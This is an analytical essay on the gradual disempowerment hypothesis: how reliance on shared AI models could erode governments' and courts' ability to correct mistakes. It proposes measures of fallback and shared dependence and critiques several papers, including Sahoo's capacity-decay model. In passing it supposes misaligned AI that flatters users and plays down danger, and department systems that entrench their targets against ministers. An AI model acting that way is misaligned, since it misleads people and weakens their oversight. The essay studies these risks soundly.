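F = correct decisions per week with the system off ÷ correct decisions per week with it on

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a week and gets 9,500 right. In a drill with its AI system off, its staff make 1,500 decisions and get 1,425 right, so F is 15 per cent. The agency should then repeat the drill with a rival supplier's system. If that brings F up to 90 per cent within a month, the agency depends on AI but not on its current supplier.

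A low score isn't always alarming. Sweden, for example, could hardly make 121 million decisions by hand each year. It matters more whether staff could keep the most urgent payments going while the agency repaired or replaced the system. Indiana dropped IBM's welfare system and brought back caseworkers, so its dependence on the system was reversible. An agency can make that change only while people who know how to handle a case are still available.

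A measure of shared dependence can show whether overseers rely on the same systems as the agencies they check:

D = Σ(eₖ × cₖ)

D is the chance that a randomly chosen executive decision and a randomly chosen court review rely on the same AI model, assuming that each relies on at most one. It is the sum of *e* × *c* over all models, where, for each model *k*, *e* is the share of executive decisions that rely on it and *c* is the share of court reviews that do. If 60 per cent of decisions and 50 per cent of reviews rely on model A, and 30 per cent of decisions and 10 per cent of reviews rely on model B, D is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.1), or 0.33.

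*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, since people may still hold the right to decide, have other options, and keep institutions that can revise the arrangement. Their loss of influence becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to restore it. Reversal time and fallback capacity are attempts to measure whether they still have one.

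Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that there is no agreed single measure of control. This is a problem for any index that reduces control to one number, such as the planned Gradual Disempowerment Index that David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An average score for control could be high because ministers' orders take effect quickly, even if the agency couldn't operate for a week without its vendor.

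### Two hard cases

Suppose a government automates its benefits agency, and the courts then correct far fewer wrong refusals. Voters object and elect the opposition, and the new government changes the system within forty days. The courts have lost power to the executive, but people as a whole still control the state. Power can therefore shift between branches without gradual disempowerment.

This case offers only limited reassurance, because elections are a crude way to correct a computer program. Robodebt survived federal elections in 2016 and 2019, and the government conceded only when it was taken to court. Most voters never received a debt notice, and those who did had no easy way to learn that the method was unlawful. Voters often need courts, auditors and legislators to tell them what has gone wrong. When the executive escapes scrutiny by those bodies, it is still formally answerable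 to voters, but they know less about what to punish.

People could also be disempowered without any shift in power between branches. The tribunal could examine the same share of refusals as before, agencies could obey its rulings, and legislators could get prompt answers, while the agency, the tribunal and the legislature's auditors all used the same two or three models to read files. If those models give too little weight to medical reports written in clumsy English, the agency will refuse claims that rely on them, the tribunal will agree, and the auditors will find no pattern. The effective review rate and V-Dem's scores need not change.

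The executive, the courts and the legislature can all depend on the same few AI models and stay in control if each branch can check a model's work without using that model, and replace it if the check fails. Without those abilities, they have lost control even if every branch still checks the others. Sharing models differs from sharing an electricity grid because a model's summary might affect which claimant a judge believes.

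A shift of power between branches still matters to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, because courts and legislatures are among the institutions that could undo a bad arrangement. If they are weakened, only the executive can undo it. A strong executive might switch off a harmful AI system faster than a divided government could, but only if its leaders wanted to, and they may be the people who benefit most from it.

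### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The main objection to the hypothesis is that it describes concentration of power under another name. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most citizens could lose power once the state no longer needs their work. But the paper argues that if AI systems do what the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies want, those people will get truthful warnings if they are losing control, and will have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the hypothesis either require misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't pursue what their owners intend, or end with a small group of humans in charge. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as those alternatives.

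In the conversation with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud replied that formal power can become empty, giving the example of kings, who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. Duvenaud also expects competition to leave whichever party governs with no choice but to disempower its own population.

The comparison with kings supports only part of this reply. It shows that a ruler can keep the title and lose the power, but not that this could happen unnoticed or that nobody would gain. English monarchs lost much of their power in open fights that other people won, as when Parliament executed Charles I and helped to drive out James II.

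A more plausible worry is that a department might train its AI system to meet the department's own targets. The system could keep pursuing those targets as ministers changed, and each new minister could find them harder to change. Reversal time would be a good test of this. If ministers' orders take effect as quickly in ten years as they do now, Davidson's view of those at the top will look right. If they take longer each year, formal authority will be losing its force even at the top.

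Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That might be true of many decisions, such as the Dutch official's refusal of a grant because the student arrived by car. But people can hand over a decision and keep the ability to take it back. This requires drills and spare staff, but it protects people if they misjudged how well the system was aligned.

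Another reply to the hypothesis is that governments can tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this makes people rely on the state instead. People who live on state support have less economic influence over the state, and the state has more influence over them. Protecting them from the economy this way would require an even more reliable government, which makes checks on the executive more important.

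Davidson finds one version of the hypothesis more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Nobody seizes power, but misalignment persists because customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, which gives companies less and less reason to sell truthful AI. People who object use less AI and lose influence.

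### Would people resist?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the people in gradual disempowerment scenarios barely react. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the trend, but Jedlička argues that they describe none that slows it. Disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance before, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide trend less likely.

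The cases in this field partly support Jedlička. Older Australians complained about the aged care tool until senators won changes, and detained immigrants in the United States filed large numbers of court petitions, which judges often granted. But in both cases people could see what they had lost. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, and that need would shrink under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

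Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if countries take different paths, those that limit AI to protect their citizens' influence could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the states where people have the least say. Researchers can test part of this by comparing the economies of countries whose governments keep more or less human control over AI. If those that keep more control don't fall behind, the competitive pressure is weaker than the hypothesis requires.

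### How fast institutions lose the ability to correct mistakes

Davidson suggests that most of the work can wait, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would damage people's ability to respond. Which of them is right depends on how quickly institutions lose the ability to correct mistakes and how easily they can rebuild it.

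Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to model this for a future in which AI matches human abilities in general. In the model, institutions chase visible crises, hand more decisions to AI because it is faster, and lose the skill to challenge its recommendations. The central equation is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

Here C is the human capacity to contest and change AI recommendations in year *t*, and D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. U is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the annual loss from delegation, at 0.08 and α, the annual loss from disuse, at 0.09. If an institution delegates everything and never uses its own judgement, it loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, leaving 39 per cent after five years and about 2 per cent after twenty.

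Sahoo defines a threshold below which rebuilding is no longer feasible, and finds that institutions reach it in 15 to 20 years with these values. With lower rates they reach it in 40 to 50 years, and with higher rates in 8 to 12. Because institutions reach the threshold in all three scenarios, Sahoo concludes that its existence doesn't depend on the chosen numbers.

Irreversible decline is an assumption of the model, not a finding, because nothing in the equation lets capacity rise. An agency that stopped delegating and used its judgement every day would keep whatever capacity it had left but never regain any. If we add training that restores a tenth of the missing capacity each year, capacity settles at 37 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.27) instead of falling towards zero, even with full delegation and complete disuse. The original equation can't be used to test whether that is enough to correct a bad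 system.

The two rates rest on very little data. For the loss from disuse, Sahoo cites findings that people lose 10 to 20 per cent of a skill each month, and scales them to 8 to 12 per cent a year, but monthly losses of that size would compound to between 72 and 93 per cent over a year. One of the works cited for this decay is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, whose title suggests that it found none. For the loss from delegation, Sahoo credits a 1989 book with measuring the effects of prison privatisation in Britain, but the first privately run prison of modern times did not open there until 1992.

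Sahoo also tests the model against the US federal budget. By Sahoo's classification, spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. But the test includes no measure of AI or of delegation to it, and a smaller budget does not show that the government has lost a skill. Sahoo also puts prevention at about 86 per cent of all federal spending in 2007, which is inconsistent with the $150 billion figure because the government spent around $2.7 trillion that year. The model is useful for stating a fear precisely, but its dates are not forecasts.

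An agency could measure the real rates at which officials lose and regain skill by having them decide similar test files without AI before a new system arrives and again each year afterwards. If they get 90 of 100 right at the start and 81 a year later, they have lost a tenth of their skill. The agency could then give half of them, chosen at random, a month of unaided casework and test everyone again. If that half returns to 90, the agency knows that the loss is reversible and roughly how much practice that takes.
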